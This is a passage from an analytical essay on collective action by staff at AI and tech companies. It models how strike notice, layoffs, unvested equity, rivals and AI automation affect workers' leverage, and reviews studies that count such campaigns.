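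### What notice and a vote change

Suppose that 200 engineers who run a developer's computing clusters want it to drop the same decision, which is worth $80 million to the company. An unannounced strike could cost it $200 million, but executives think there is only a 30 per cent chance that the engineers will stay out long enough to cause that loss. The expected loss is $60 million, less than the decision is worth, so the company refuses.

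If the engineers hold a ballot and give notice, managers can train substitutes and postpone sensitive work, which cuts the possible loss to $120 million. But a strong yes vote persuades executives that the chance of a long strike is 80 per cent. The expected loss rises to $96 million, so the company concedes.

In this model, a ballot with notice helps if it raises the strike's credibility by a larger factor than it reduces the damage. Here credibility rises by a factor of 2.7 and damage falls by a factor of 1.7. If executives had already put the chance of a long strike at 60 per cent, the engineers would have done better to walk out unannounced, which would have made the company's expected loss $120 million. Staff with a reputation for carrying out their threats therefore gain less from a vote than staff who have never stopped work.

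Staff action usually has less force when the employer can complete the decision during the notice period. Once a company has released a model or signed a contract, staff have to make it reverse course, which is usually harder for the company than waiting would have been.

Credibility also fades. Boag and colleagues found that some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, succeeded with only 1 to 3 per cent of the workforce involved. Companies later became more willing to endure bad press. If executives expect no further action after an open letter, they can wait for the coverage to end.

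### What weakens staff leverage

Layoffs make leaving more frightening and replacements easier to find. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that after two rounds of layoffs people were afraid of being on the next list. Several interviewees, including engineers, were out of work, some for well over a year. Yet layoffs gave staff a reason to organise, and one union used its bargaining power to win better severance pay. Layoffs seem to weaken threats to resign more reliably than they weaken the wish for a union.

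Unvested equity, meaning shares that employees have not yet earned, makes resigning more expensive. Someone due $1 million in shares over the next two years loses them by leaving today, unless a new employer makes up the loss. Equity can also discourage employees who plan to stay from protesting, since a protest may lower the company's value. At one firm in the study by Sum and colleagues, investors withdrew funding after a union campaign became public. The firm's valuation fell sharply, and managers told staff, many of whom had money at stake, that voting for the union could kill the company.

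Rivals can strengthen or weaken staff action. A competitor that is hiring makes it easier to leave, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's employees. But a competitor that wants the disputed contract makes the employer more reluctant to give it up, and staff who mainly want to stop the technology may see little point in risking their jobs if the competitor would supply it anyway. Customers can also protect themselves through the contract. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) reports that companies have begun to accept clauses that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. An employer bound by such a clause would lose more by giving way, because it would also be breaking the contract.

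AI systems that take over a developer's coding and research may eventually matter more than any of this. Belfield wrote in 2020 that a growing supply of graduates could make researchers easier to replace, but AI agents could increase the supply of labour much faster. They could also keep running experiments during a strike. If they cut the delay caused by the ten researchers' departure from two months to three weeks, the expected loss in that example would fall from $100 million to about $35 million. A company that needs fewer staff also has fewer people who might notice a troubling project and tell their colleagues.

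The evidence from 2026 is mostly about what staff expect automation to do. The AI company employees who signed the July letter thought automated AI research was close enough to need a way of pacing it. Union organisers at Google DeepMind want to win recognition before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable. Automation affected lower-paid staff earlier. A data analyst told Sum and colleagues that the job had turned into labelling data for systems meant to automate it, and called this "work that makes yourself obsolete". The analyst later learned that hundreds of people in India who had done the same labelling had lost their jobs because the AI no longer required their work.

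Automation has probably weakened the bargaining position of large groups of staff more than that of the most sought-after individuals. Developers were still offering a few researchers enormous sums in 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if AI could already replace them. For a while, automation might strengthen the position of the few people who direct the AI agents and check their results, because each week without them would hold up more work. That advantage would disappear if the agents could also do the directing and checking.

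### What happens when the objectors leave

Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 staff object to its military work. Half of the objectors resign, and the company hires 100 replacements, of whom only five object, because people with strong objections rarely apply. The number of objectors has fallen from 200 to 105 without anyone changing their mind.

The people who leave first are also likely to be those who would have started the next protest. Granovetter's first crowd has 100 people, with thresholds from 0 to 99 for how many others must act before they join. If only the person with a threshold of 0 leaves, none of the other 99 ever act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 50, so an opinion survey would barely detect the change.

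Such departures were fairly common even before the disputes of the 2020s. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16 per cent of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Employers can also pay staff to leave. Two organisers interviewed by Sum and colleagues belonged to a union that dissolved after the company offered every employee a buyout. Most staff took it, including the remaining organisers, though many later had doubts because they could not find jobs that paid as well.

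A conflict that drives some staff to resign can make others more determined to organise. The people who quit over Maven wrote accounts that helped persuade their colleagues. Using statistical analysis, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that activism over social issues made activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that campaigning together builds solidarity and brings staff into conflict with management. Google DeepMind's union drive, which began after Google dropped its pledge on weapons, fits this pattern.

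### What researchers have counted

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, searched a news archive for collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. They found more than 300, of which 25 involved AI, and ten of those 25 opposed specific corporate contracts. Engineers and researchers mostly argued that they should have a say in how others used the products of their work, which is the kind of claim that labour law protects least.

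Boag and colleagues coded 150 ethics-related actions from the same archive. Almost half were letters or petitions, and only 11 were protest strikes, none of which involved a majority of a company's workforce. Part of the reason is low union membership, which IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* puts at 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services.

Abdalla went through nearly 12,000 newspaper articles about Google and Microsoft and found 153 actions, including individual acts such as leaking or suing. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla thinks successes have become rarer too, partly because companies now retaliate more. But the decline in recorded actions may instead reflect newspapers losing interest, and Abdalla could not correct for editors' choices about what to cover.

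| Study | Evidence | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Prominent cases, 2013 to 2019 | How often campaigns fail |
| Nedzhvetskaya and Tan | 25 AI-related actions, 2010 to 2020 | How many actions went unreported, especially outside the English-language press |
| Boag and colleagues | 150 actions up to 2021 | Whether a particular action made a campaign succeed |
| Abdalla | 153 actions at two companies, up to March 2025 | Whether activism fell or only the coverage did |
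| Sum and colleagues | Interviews with 44 organisers | What staff who never organised think |
| Tan and colleagues | Regression on an original data set | Whether employers gave way |

These studies are less independent than they look, since two share an archive and several discuss Maven at length. None provides a reliable success rate. To estimate one, researchers would need a list of campaigns that includes unreported failures and, ideally, a set of similar company decisions that staff did not oppose, for comparison.

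Coverage of famous successes could make staff campaigns look much more successful than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff run 100 campaigns and win ten, and that reporters cover eight of the wins but only 18 of the 90 failures. Anyone who relied on the news would count eight wins in 26 campaigns, a success rate of 31 per cent instead of 10. Some successes also go unreported, because an executive who drops a plan after two senior researchers object in private has no reason to tell a reporter.
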